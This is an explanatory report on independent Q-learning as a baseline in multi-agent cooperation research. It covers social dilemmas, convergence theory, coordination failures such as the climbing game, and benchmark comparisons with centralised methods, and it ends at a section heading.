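# Independent Q-learning as a baseline for multi-agent cooperation research

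## What is an independent Q-learner, and why do its guarantees fail among other learners?

In independent Q-learning, several agents in a shared environment learn at the same time, each running Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Each agent learns only from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. The agents do not send messages, pool rewards or model one another. Researchers have tried such learners in multi-agent tasks since the early 1990s. Researchers studying cooperation use them as a baseline because they show what self-interested learning produces without a mechanism meant to encourage cooperation.

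Watkins designed Q-learning for one agent in an environment that follows fixed rules. In that setting, an agent that keeps trying every action will provably learn, eventually, which ones are best. The proof does not apply to two learners, because each is part of the other's environment and both keep changing as they learn. Multi-agent researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*.

### The games

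Many of the experiments use very small games. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives a payoff that depends on both choices. The usual numbers, with the letters that researchers give them, are these:

| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
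| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting gives an agent a higher reward whether its partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A *social dilemma* is a game with this structure, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

A *policy* is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In a repeated game, the same players meet over multiple rounds and their policies can depend on what happened earlier, so mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

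In a *common-reward game*, which control engineers call a team, all agents receive the same reward, so no agent has a reason to cheat and the only problem is coordination. For example, two agents might each pick left or right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Some common-reward games, such as the climbing game, also have equilibria that are worse for every agent than another equilibrium.

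### The update rule

A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, a *Q-value*, for every combination of state and action. The Q-value is a running estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that state and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each round the learner changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. The maximum is taken over all actions b available in s′, so it is the best the learner currently expects from there on. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience moves the Q-value. The *discount factor* γ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's reward relative to this round's. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for about a third as much as the same reward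 now.

The experimenter chooses what goes into the state. A *memoryless learner* has only one state, so in the prisoner's dilemma its table has two numbers, Q(C) for cooperating and Q(D) for defecting. A *memory-one learner*'s state is what both players did in the previous round, so its table has four states and eight numbers. When a memoryless learner faces a partner with fixed habits, discounting eventually adds the same amount to both Q-values and doesn't change their order.

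A Q-learner has to explore, because if it always took its best-rated action, a single bad first trial could make it avoid a better action forever. Under *epsilon-greedy* exploration, the learner takes its best-rated action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. In many versions the random pick can be the best-rated action itself, as in the algorithms in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015). With two actions and ε = 0.1, such a learner takes the other action in 5% of rounds. This 5% is its *exploration rate* in the strict sense, though papers often report ε instead.

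*Boltzmann* exploration accounts for how far apart the Q-values are. The learner picks action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. If Q(C) is 1 and Q(D) is 2, the chance of cooperation is 48% at a temperature of 10, 27% at 1, and less than one in 20,000 at 0.1.

### Five rounds by hand

In this example, two memoryless learners, A and B, start with every Q-value at 0 and use a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate of 0.8. The learning rate is far higher than most experimenters would choose, so that the example needs only a few rounds. Each new Q-value is therefore 0.2 times the old one plus 0.8 times the reward.

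| Round | A plays | B plays | Rewards (A, B) | A's Q(C), Q(D) | B's Q(C), Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | 2.40, 0 | 2.40, 0 |
| 2 | D (exploring) | C | 5, 0 | 2.40, 4.00 | 0.48, 0 |
| 3 | D | D (exploring) | 1, 1 | 2.40, 1.60 | 0.48, 0.80 |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 | 0.48, 1.60 | 0.48, 4.16 |
| 5 | D | D | 1, 1 | 0.48, 1.12 | 0.48, 1.63 |

In round 1 all values are tied and both learners happen to cooperate. In round 2 A tries defection and earns 5. B cooperates again, but its value for cooperating drops from 2.40 to 0.48. Cooperation is still B's highest-valued action, so B defects in round 3 only because it is exploring.

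In round 4, A goes back to cooperating because the mutual defection in round 3 lowered its value for defecting from 4.00 to 1.60, below its value of 2.40 for cooperating. But that 2.40 dates from round 1, when B cooperated. B now prefers to defect, so A gets nothing. From round 5 both learners prefer to defect. Further mutual defection moves both Q(D) values towards 1, which is still above their Q(C) values of 0.48, so they keep defecting until exploration disrupts the pattern.

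### The single-agent guarantee

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with one learner and a fixed environment, the Q-values converge with probability 1 to the true long-run values of the actions under the best policy. The learner can then follow the best policy by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

The environment must be a Markov process with finitely many states. The average reward and the probability of each next state must depend only on the current state and action, and this dependence must not change over time. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this is a strong condition, but argue that in a random environment no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. Rewards must be bounded, and the Q-values must be stored in a look-up table, because Watkins had shown that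 the method can fail when they are stored in other ways.

The learning rates for each state and action must also add up to infinity, while their squares add up to something finite. A rate of 1/n on the nth trial of an action meets this condition. The infinite sum allows the Q-value to move as far as it needs to from a bad starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the steps small enough for random noise to average out. With a discount factor of 0, a learning rate of 1/n makes the Q-value the average of every reward the action has earned. A constant learning rate fails the condition, and the Q-values keep fluctuating around the correct value.

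The theorem places almost no conditions on how the learner explores. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that its update uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the learner takes it. Singh et al., in a 2000 paper about on-policy methods, point out that convergence proofs for off-policy methods need fewer details about exploration. This advantage disappears with two learners, because each agent's exploration is part of the other's environment.

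### What a learning partner changes

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p. Cooperating earns 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, an average of 3p. Defecting earns 5 if the partner cooperates and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4p. While p is fixed, the learner can estimate both averages. Similarly, in a game with states, a learner whose partners all hold fixed policies faces a single-agent problem, so the Watkins and Dayan theorem applies. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) explains that the theorem no longer applies once every agent runs epsilon-greedy Q-learning. The agents can still try every action infinitely often and shrink their learning rates on schedule, but each no longer faces a fixed Markov environment.

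Under epsilon-greedy exploration, p can change abruptly. With ε = 0.1, a partner cooperates 95% of the time when its Q-value for cooperation is the higher of the two, and 5% of the time when its Q-value for defection is higher. When defection overtakes cooperation in the partner's Q-values, the value of defecting against it falls at once from 4.8 to 1.2, and the value of cooperating falls from 2.85 to 0.15.

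The movement can mislead the learner even in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better by 1 + p at every value of p, because the learner measures the two actions in different rounds. If it measured both at the same time, the movement would be harmless. Instead, it can compare a value of 2.85 for cooperating, left over from when the partner was cooperating, with a current value of 1.2 for defecting. It will then prefer to cooperate, as A did in round 4.

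In the left-or-right game, which action is better can change as the partner learns. If the partner goes left with probability p, then going left is worth p and going right is worth 1 − p, so the better action changes when p crosses one half. Two agents that have failed to match may both switch, fail again and switch back. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) describes the same problem in a slightly larger game, where each agent adjusts to a policy that the other has dropped by the time the adjustment takes effect.

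Independent Q-learners often converge even without a guarantee. Arslan and Yüksel review results for the simplest case, a repeated game without states in which agents ignore the future and use Boltzmann exploration. David Leslie and Edmund Collins had shown that two such learners converge in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in partnership games, where both have the same payoffs. In Shapley's game, a three-action game in which the players' best replies cycle, the same learners can oscillate forever. Arslan and Yüksel knew of no analytical results about plain Q-learning in games with states.

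### Old experience

The shrinking learning rates that the theorem requires make a learner slow to adapt when its partner changes. Suppose a learner has defected 1,000 times against a partner that cooperated 90% of the time, and correctly estimates the value of defecting at 4.6. The partner then starts cooperating only 10% of the time, and the true value falls to 1.4. With a learning rate of 1/n, the learner would need, on average, another 31,000 trials to bring its estimate down to 1.5. With a constant rate of 0.1, it would need 33. Under a constant rate the estimate never fully settles, but old experience loses its influence, which is useful when the other agents are also learning. Yongacoglu and colleagues base their 2023 method on this point.

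This problem is worse in a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network to handle environments too large to list. A deep Q-network usually trains on random samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences. Each experience records a state, an action, a reward and the next state, but not the partner's policy at the time. An entry that pairs defection with a reward of 5 was accurate when the partner cooperated, but the network will keep training on it long after the partner has stopped. Suppose half of the buffer comes from a partner that cooperated 90% of the time and half from the same partner at 10%. The network then learns that defecting is worth 3.0, which is the correct value against a partner that cooperates half the time, even though this partner never cooperated at that rate.

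Watkins and Dayan's proof helps explain why replay is safe for one agent. They imagine writing each past experience on a card and stacking the cards in a deck. Drawing cards according to certain rules produces an artificial environment, and the learner's current Q-values are exactly the optimal values for that environment. As the deck grows, the artificial environment approaches the real one, because all the cards are fair samples of the same process. When the partner has been learning, the cards come from many different processes, so there is no single process for the deck to approach. A smaller replay buffer discards old cards sooner, but it also loses some of the variety that makes replay useful.

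### Learners that are not independent

A *joint-action learner* observes what the other agents did after each round and keeps a Q-value for each combination of everyone's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, it stores four Q-values per state, compared with two for an independent learner. With ten agents and two actions each, it stores 1,024 per state, while an independent learner still stores two. Several early methods with proofs used joint-action learners, and many of these methods also required agents to exchange their objectives and work out an equilibrium at every step. Arslan and Yüksel object that agents pursuing their own interests have no evident reason to do this.

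Yongacoglu and colleagues would prefer to call an agent that conditions only on its own actions a "local action learner", because other authors use "independent" for any agent that updates its policy selfishly. A memory-one learner is a borderline case because its state includes the partner's last move. It still counts as independent in this report, since it keeps values only for its own actions and updates them from its own rewards.

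In *shared-table self-play*, both players act from one Q-table, and each round updates it twice. Programmers like this method because it is simple and learns from twice the data. But the two players always have the same policy and update it at the same time. If they are memoryless, the situation in round 4 above, where one learner prefers to cooperate and the other to defect, cannot arise. Results from this training may therefore not hold for two separate learners, even with the same game and settings.

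### Repairs and their price

One way to deal with all the agents changing at once is to have them all stop changing for a while. Arslan and Yüksel divide time into long *exploration phases*, during which each agent follows one policy, apart from occasional random actions, and runs ordinary Q-learning. Because its partners do the same, each agent's environment is fixed for the length of the phase and the single-agent theory holds. At the end of the phase, the agent checks its policy against its Q-values and keeps it if it is within a small tolerance of the best. Otherwise, it switches to a near-best policy or, with a set probability, keeps its current one anyway. This chance of not switching, called inertia, breaks the cycle in the left-or-right game because eventually one agent switches while the other doesn't.

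Arslan and Yüksel prove that the procedure leads to equilibrium in every *weakly acyclic* game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any starting set of policies, the agents can reach an equilibrium by switching to best replies one at a time. This includes all common-reward games. With long enough phases, the probability that the agents are at an equilibrium can be made arbitrarily close to 1. If the phases lengthen fast enough, play converges to an equilibrium.

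Arslan and Yüksel tested how long the phases need to be, using a prisoner's dilemma with a state that shows, with 70% reliability, whether both players cooperated in the previous round. Each player has four possible policies, which makes sixteen pairs, and two of those pairs are equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In the other, both cooperate when the state indicates past cooperation and defect otherwise. A randomly chosen pair would be an equilibrium one time in eight. With phases of 10 rounds, the learners were at an equilibrium 26% of the time. The figure rose to 53% with 25 rounds, 93% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. So an agent in this tiny game has to wait something like a thousand rounds for each chance to revise its policy, whereas a plain Q-learner can revise its policy after every round.

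The 99% counts both equilibria together, so it does not measure how often the agents cooperated. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (2023) studies which equilibrium the agents reach. When phases are long enough for Q-learning to converge, the policy changes form a Markov chain, and under some further assumptions a formula gives the probability of ending at each equilibrium.

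The 2015 method also needs all agents to start and end their phases together, which is awkward for agents that are not supposed to communicate. Yongacoglu and colleagues removed this requirement in 2023. Their agents choose their own phase lengths, within a fixed ratio of one another, and use small constant learning rates so that they can forget what they learned before a partner's latest change. In 500 simulated runs of a game with two agents and two states, the share of runs at equilibrium rose from 26% at the start to 62% after 10,000 rounds and 98% after 40,000. The starting share is about what chance would give, since four of the sixteen pairs of policies are equilibria. Phases lasted 10,000 rounds on average, so each agent needed only about four revisions, spread over many rounds.

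In a common-reward game, agents can reach an equilibrium that is far worse than the best one. An older method, distributed Q-learning, deals with this by raising Q-values after good results and ignoring bad ones, on the assumption that a partner's exploration caused them. It provably finds the best joint policy in deterministic environments but does badly in stochastic ones. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) gave what they describe as the first proof that independent learners can reach the best joint policy in common-reward games with random state changes. Each agent scores its policy at the end of a phase and compares the score with its best from recent phases. If the policy falls short, the agent is much more likely to try another one at random, so good joint policies last longer than bad ones.

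This approach has considerable drawbacks. In simulations of a game with two agents, two states and two actions, phases lasted between 5,000 and 10,000 rounds. The agents had to keep their phases synchronised, and they discarded their Q-values after each one. They could never stop experimenting with whole policies. In one configuration, they spent 64% of phases at the best joint policy when a satisfied agent experimented 5% of the time, and 97% when it did so 0.1% of the time. The random search also scales badly, because the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With two actions and twenty states, each agent has more than a million policies.

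Later theory covers other kinds of independent learner, but its positive results still depend on special structure in the game. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves that independent agents that see only their own payoffs can reach approximate equilibrium in two-agent zero-sum games and in common-reward games with any number of agents. These agents are not plain Q-learners, because they also keep a policy separate from their value estimates. A proof for every game would be harder to obtain, since computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general even for a one-round game, as *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) notes.

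Computational hardness is irrelevant in the prisoner's dilemma. Two memoryless learners guaranteed to reach equilibrium would end in mutual defection, because that is their only equilibrium. Such learners can cooperate only if that guarantee fails.

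## Why is it used as a baseline, and how well does it perform?

Most methods for getting agents to cooperate add something to ordinary learning, such as a channel for messages, a shared reward, a model of the partner, or a *centralised critic*, a network that uses every agent's observations during training to estimate how well the team will do. To measure what the addition contributes, researchers also train agents without it, such as independent Q-learners. If two groups of learners differ only in that one can send messages, and that group earns more reward, the messages account for the gain.

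For example, suppose reward sharing gives each player in the prisoner's dilemma the sum of both payoffs. Each player then receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. If independent learners defect under the original payoffs and cooperate under the summed ones, the change in rewards must be the cause, because the learners are otherwise the same.

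This reasoning fails when the two groups differ in some other way. An experimenter may spend weeks tuning the learning rate and exploration schedule of a new method but run the baseline at its default settings, in which case part of the gain comes from the tuning. The new method may also see more of the environment, use a larger network or train for longer. If the baseline learns nothing, for instance because rewards are too rare, beating it proves little.

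### Hunters and prey

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) used independent Q-learners as the benchmark for several kinds of cooperation. Hunters on a small grid tried to catch prey that moved at random. A hunter's state was the relative position of the nearest prey, if one was close enough to see. Each hunter received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move.

In one set of experiments, where a single hunter could capture prey alone, hunters that shared a policy or replayed each other's successful hunts learned faster than independent hunters, but the independent hunters eventually did just as well. Sharing sightings helped only when the hunters could see far enough. It slowed learning for short-sighted hunters, because the one reporting a prey tended to lose sight of it before the other could catch up.

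Independent hunters did much worse when a capture required two hunters on or beside the prey's cell. With two prey on the grid, each hunter learned to head straight for a prey, and the hunters often chased different ones. Tan then added the partner's position to each hunter's state. The larger table slowed learning at first, but these hunters soon overtook the independent ones and ended up performing much better. They also outperformed independent hunters when there was only one prey, which Tan took as a sign that they had learned to herd it.

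The hunters that could see their partners were also independent Q-learners, because they still ran Q-learning on their own rewards and sent no messages. They differed only in having a more informative state. The original hunters therefore failed because of what they could observe, and Tan fixed this without changing how they learned.

### Six hundred repeated games

Over the next fifteen years, researchers designed many learning algorithms specifically for games. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) compared ten learning or fixed strategies and a random player. One was a plain memoryless Q-learner. The others included fictitious play, which picks the best reply to how often the partner has chosen each action so far, and AWESOME, which checks whether the partner is playing an equilibrium. There were also several gradient methods,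 which gradually shift probability towards the actions that earn higher rewards.

The 600 games had two players and between two and ten actions each. They came from 13 families, including price competition between firms, the traveller's dilemma, and dispersion games, in which players do well by choosing different actions. Every algorithm played every algorithm, including itself, in every game, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1.

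Q-learning had the highest average reward, 0.714, but this was not significantly higher than the 0.710 earned by RV, a gradient method. Both did significantly better than the other nine algorithms. The random player earned 0.480. Q-learning was also the best algorithm, or statistically tied for best, in 10 of the 13 families.

Zawadzki and colleagues also measured *regret*, the extra reward a player would have earned by always playing the best single action against the moves its opponent actually made. Q-learning had the lowest average regret, 0.008, and had none in 89.5% of its matches. It earned less than the amount it could have guaranteed itself in only 1.8% of matches, compared with 7.4% for AWESOME, the next best. Most algorithms earned less against copies of themselves than against others, but Q-learning earned more.

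Dispersion games, in which agents should choose different actions, show one way a more elaborate algorithm can do worse than Q-learning. Two agents using fictitious play can keep switching together, like the agents in the left-or-right game, and so keep choosing the same action. Some of these pairs failed to coordinate in every recorded round. Random exploration can break such a cycle, and Q-learning outperformed every other algorithm tested on these games.

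The comparison was large but not entirely even. Zawadzki and colleagues mostly took the settings for the competing algorithms from earlier papers and did not tune them. One gradient method, GIGA-WoLF, ran with settings its designer had chosen to produce smooth curves in experiments ten times as long. Q-learning has only three settings, all easy to choose, and the researchers concede that this may partly explain its success. Over half of the games also had a single one-round equilibrium, so the players did not have to settle on one of several. Average reward also doesn't measure cooperation, since a player can earn a lot by exploiting its partner.

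### Deep networks on team tasks

By 2020 most multi-agent researchers were using neural networks and common-reward games, so their comparisons tested coordination rather than self-interest. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compares nine algorithms on 25 common-reward tasks.

Two of the nine, VDN and QMIX, use *value decomposition*. Each agent has its own Q-network, but the networks are trained together so that their combined Q-values predict the team's reward. VDN adds the Q-values, while QMIX combines them with another network, designed so that if every agent picks its own highest-rated action, the team gets the highest-rated joint action. After training, each agent acts using only its own Q-values. These methods are otherwise close to independent Q-learning, so comparing them with it helps show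 the effect of training the networks together.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how far each update can move them. It learns from fresh experience rather than from a replay buffer. The benchmark includes an independent version of PPO and MAPPO, a version with a centralised critic. The table gives each algorithm's best average score during training for six of the tasks. Scores are comparable only within a row.

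| Task | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, small grid, 2 agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, large grid, 4 agents | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 21.2 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 19.4 | 18.2 |
| StarCraft, mixed team of 10 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Predators chasing a trained prey | 22.2 | 24.5 | 31.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
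| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 31.8 | 49.4 |

In foraging, agents collect food on a grid, and some items need several agents at once. Independent Q-learning did at least as well as both value decomposition methods in five of the seven foraging tasks, including the small grid in the table, where both agents had to lift every item together. Value decomposition was clearly better with the ten-unit StarCraft team, and QMIX was well ahead in the predator task.

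In the warehouse, robots must find a requested shelf and deliver it before they receive any reward. Independent Q-learning learned almost nothing there. VDN and QMIX also failed, while independent PPO scored 31.8, so independence can't be the whole reason. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute much of independent Q-learning's trouble with coordination to outdated experience in its replay buffer. The PPO methods also trained for 40 million steps in the warehouse, compared with 4 million for the Q-learning methods. The researchers consider this fair because a replay buffer lets a learner use each step many times.

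The two PPO versions had equal amounts of experience, so the rise from 31.8 to 49.4 is much better evidence for the centralised critic. In another matched comparison, using a simpler method called advantage actor-critic, a centralised critic raised the score from 6.5 to 10.3 with four robots in a larger warehouse. The scores were nearly equal, at 8.2 and 8.4, with two robots in the small warehouse. Four robots can block one another in the narrow passages, but two rarely do.

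Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately, on one task from each environment, which removes the most obvious source of unfairness. But the agents behind these scores all shared one network, with an extra input identifying the agent being controlled. This resembles shared-table self-play, and it raised average scores in every environment except the small matrix games, so strictly independent learners would probably have scored lower.

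### Independent PPO on StarCraft

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) made a stronger case for independent learning in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* They trained independent PPO on 16 StarCraft battles, in which a team of units fights the game's built-in opponent. It won 80% of battles on a hard map called corridor, where MAPPO won none, and 60% on another hard map, where MAPPO won 9%. It also beat QMIX on three difficult maps.

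However, the researchers had adjusted independent PPO's settings for each map and had taken MAPPO's results from another team's paper. They did have some direct evidence of independent PPO's advantage, because their own version with a centralised critic also did worse on several hard maps. But the advantage largely disappeared when Papoudakis and colleagues tuned both methods. Independent PPO scored 18.0 on the corridor map and MAPPO scored 17.1, which is about level, and MAPPO was far ahead on two of the other four maps. Even so, the original results show that independent learners can win some battles that researchers had thought too hard for them.

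PPO *clips* its updates, so once an action's probability has changed by more than about 20%, the learner gains nothing by moving it further in that update. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping, the agents did badly on all six maps tested, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it. The researchers suggest that clipping reduces non-stationarity by blocking sudden, damaging changes of policy, which an epsilon-greedy Q-learner does not limit in this way.

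### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested eleven algorithms on harder common-reward tasks, including some in which agents see only images. Several methods with more elaborate exploration, which had led on StarCraft or a football game, did worse than older methods. In one kitchen task, where two cooks share a ring-shaped room, every algorithm tested failed.

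None of the eleven algorithms in the 2025 tests was an independent learner, which limits what the results can show about centralised training. In a foraging task with five agents on a 20-by-20 grid, for example, advantage actor-critic with a centralised critic scored 0.78 and QMIX scored 0.01. The centralised critic may have contributed little to that difference, because on the large foraging grid in the 2020 benchmark the same method scored 1.00 with a centralised critic and 0.99 without one. Including an independent version in the 2025 tests would have settled the question. Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran the algorithms at published or default settings, without extensive tuning.

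Researchers also still use plain tables. In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) compared independent and centralised Q-learning in a predator-prey chase on an 8-by-8 grid. The centralised method worked like a joint-action learner for a whole team, trained on the team's summed rewards. Each agent on a centralised team then chose its own action by averaging over what its teammates might do. Both kinds of learner saw the whole grid, so the independent ones were not handicapped as Tan's hunters were. The researchers tested all four combinations of predator and prey methods, with ten random seeds each.

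When predators and prey moved at the same speed, episodes were shortest when both sides learned independently, so independent predators caught independent prey sooner than centralised predators did. Atif and colleagues conclude that centralised learning has no consistent advantage. However, independent predators took much longer to catch centralised prey, and a longer episode is a success for the prey. The centralised learner also had to fill a larger Q-table in the same 40,000 episodes.

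### Which tasks suit independent learners

Independent learners do best on loosely coupled tasks, where an agent's best action depends little on what the others do. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, tested independent deep Q-learning on four games from PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments. In their version of Space Invaders, two players share a score for shooting aliens and can move past each other freely, so each can do well without coordinating. Independent Q-learning beat QMIX and two other team methods in this game, though MAPPO did best. Those three used networks with a memory of earlier observations, and adding memory also lowered the scores of Q-learning and MAPPO, so the results may be only weak evidence against centralised training.

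In Pong, where the players compete, independent Q-learning won more than half its games. Only a method that models its opponent did better, and only slightly, because a player mostly needs to follow the ball, regardless of who hit it.

Frequent rewards help too, because an agent soon finds out which of its actions led to them. StarCraft units, for example, earn rewards throughout a battle. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a long battle also breaks difficult coordination into a series of easier steps. Papoudakis and colleagues say that a foraging agent can do fairly well by walking towards food, especially when others are nearby, and trying to pick it up.

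Hidden information makes coordination harder. In another of the PettingZoo games, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only its partner can identify. Independent Q-learning did poorly until Lee and colleagues gave it a memory of past observations, which brought it level with the multi-agent methods. Tan's hunters also needed only a better state to improve.

Independent Q-learning was less successful when three predators chased a faster prey. Its predators never learned to trap the prey together, while MAPPO's did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared network, but MAPPO's predators also had separate networks, so MAPPO's centralised critic is the more likely explanation. The scores exaggerate the difference, though, because each method also trained its own prey, and the prey trained by independent Q-learning was the best at escaping.

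The warehouse results show that sparse rewards are a problem for many kinds of learner. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition needs frequent rewards, but QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX, is a partial counterexample. In the 2025 benchmark, it averaged 11.7 in a hard warehouse task where QMIX scored 0, although its results varied widely between runs.

The hardest tasks for independent learners combine sparse rewards with tight coordination. If two agents must each take the right action at the same moment, and each does so by chance once in 100 tries, they will succeed together about once in 10,000. An agent that takes the right action will go unrewarded 99 times out of 100 because its partner did something else.

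## Why do they miss the best joint outcome even when it suits everyone?

Independent Q-learners can miss the best joint outcome even in a common-reward game small enough that they try every combination of actions many times. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the standard example, the *climbing game*. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the resulting cell of the payoff table.

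| First agent's action | Second agent plays High | Second agent plays Middle | Second agent plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Middle | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| High | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Both agents do best by playing High together, which pays 11. But if one plays High while the other plays Middle, both lose 30.

### From 5 to 7, but not to 11

Early in training both agents explore heavily, so each faces a partner that acts more or less at random. Against such a partner, the first agent averages 3.7 from Safe, −7.7 from Middle and −6.3 from High. The second agent averages 1.7 from Safe, −5.7 from Middle and −6.3 from High. Both therefore come to prefer Safe, which earns them a combined 5.

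They do not stay there, because the cell with a payoff of 5 is not an equilibrium. Once the first agent plays Safe most of the time, the second can earn 6 by switching to Middle. The first agent can then raise the payoff from 6 to 7 by switching to Middle too. From there, neither agent gains by switching alone, because trying High gives −30 and going back to Safe gives 6 or 0, depending on which agent switches.

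Researchers call the initial mistake *relative overgeneralisation*. The learner prefers an action that does fairly well with any partner action over one that is best with the right partner action. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, take the term from R. P. Wiegand's 2003 thesis on coevolution, a method that evolves separate populations of candidate solutions side by side. Each candidate's score depends on its partners, so candidates that do fairly well with many partners spread at the expense of those that need a particular one. Panait and colleagues note that this moves the search from the best solution towards a robust one, which may be what the designer wants.

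High is worth choosing only if the other agent is likely to choose it too. Suppose the second agent plays High with probability q and Middle otherwise. The first agent then averages 11q − 30(1 − q) from High and 6(1 − q) from Safe, so High is better only if q is above 36/47, or about 77%. If the second agent's alternative is Safe instead of Middle, the penalty for a miss is much smaller and the threshold falls to 31%. Two agents that have settled on Middle play High only when they explore, so q is far below both thresholds.

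A patient agent might accept some losses to draw its partner towards High. Each failed attempt yields −30 instead of 7, a loss of 37, while success yields 11, a gain of only 4 a round, so making up for one failure takes more than nine successful rounds. An independent learner cannot plan such an attempt, because its table has only one number for High, which mixes the rewards of 11 with those of −30.

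### The 1998 experiments

Claus and Boutilier started with a game in which each agent chose left or right, and the agents received a reward of 10 if their choices matched. The agents used Boltzmann exploration with a temperature that fell over time. Within 50 rounds, independent learners almost always matched, settling on left in about half of the 100 runs and on right in about half.

In the climbing game, the researchers started the temperature at 10,000 and lowered it gradually over about 2,500 rounds. The agents first settled on the cell that pays 5. The second agent then moved to Middle, the first followed, and they stayed at the cell that pays 7.

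Claus and Boutilier also introduced the *penalty game*, which has two equally good outcomes:

| First agent's action | Second agent plays Left | Second agent plays Centre | Second agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | k |
| Centre | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right | k | 0 | 10 |

The penalty k is zero or negative. Left and Right each average (10 + k)/3 against a random partner, while Centre averages 2/3, so Centre looks best once k falls below −8. Claus and Boutilier trained joint-action learners at penalties from 0 to −100, with 100 runs at each. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached a cell with a payoff of 10. Claus and Boutilier report the same general pattern for independent learners.

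Joint-action learners have more information than independent learners, but in the left-or-right game they coordinated only slightly faster. In the climbing game, a joint-action learner stores all nine payoffs, so it can learn that playing High together yields 11. But when it chooses an action, it weights those payoffs by how often its partner has played each action. If the partner has played Middle 93% of the time and the other two actions equally often, the learner values High at about −28. An independent learner with the same experience would get roughly the same value by averaging its rewards.

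Joint-action learners can also be slow to adapt when a partner changes its action. After the second agent moves from Safe to Middle, the first has to see many rounds of Middle before they outweigh its long record of the second agent choosing Safe. Claus and Boutilier got better results in early trials when agents based their beliefs only on recent rounds.

Claus and Boutilier then made joint-action learners optimistic. Agents that rated each action by its best possible result did badly in the penalty game, because Left and Right both had a best result of 10 and the agents had no basis for choosing between them. Agents that also weighed how likely the partner was to match reached a cell that yields 10 every time. The researchers thought little could be done for independent learners, which never see the joint payoffs.

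Claus and Boutilier (1998) argued that both independent and joint-action learners will eventually reach some equilibrium in a repeated common-reward game, provided that learning rates shrink as the single-agent theorem requires and exploration declines slowly enough for the agents to keep trying every action. The argument doesn't establish which equilibrium they reach. It is also of limited practical use, because each step towards a better equilibrium needs one agent to explore while the other keeps its action the same, and such steps take longer as exploration declines.

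### How much depends on the exploration schedule

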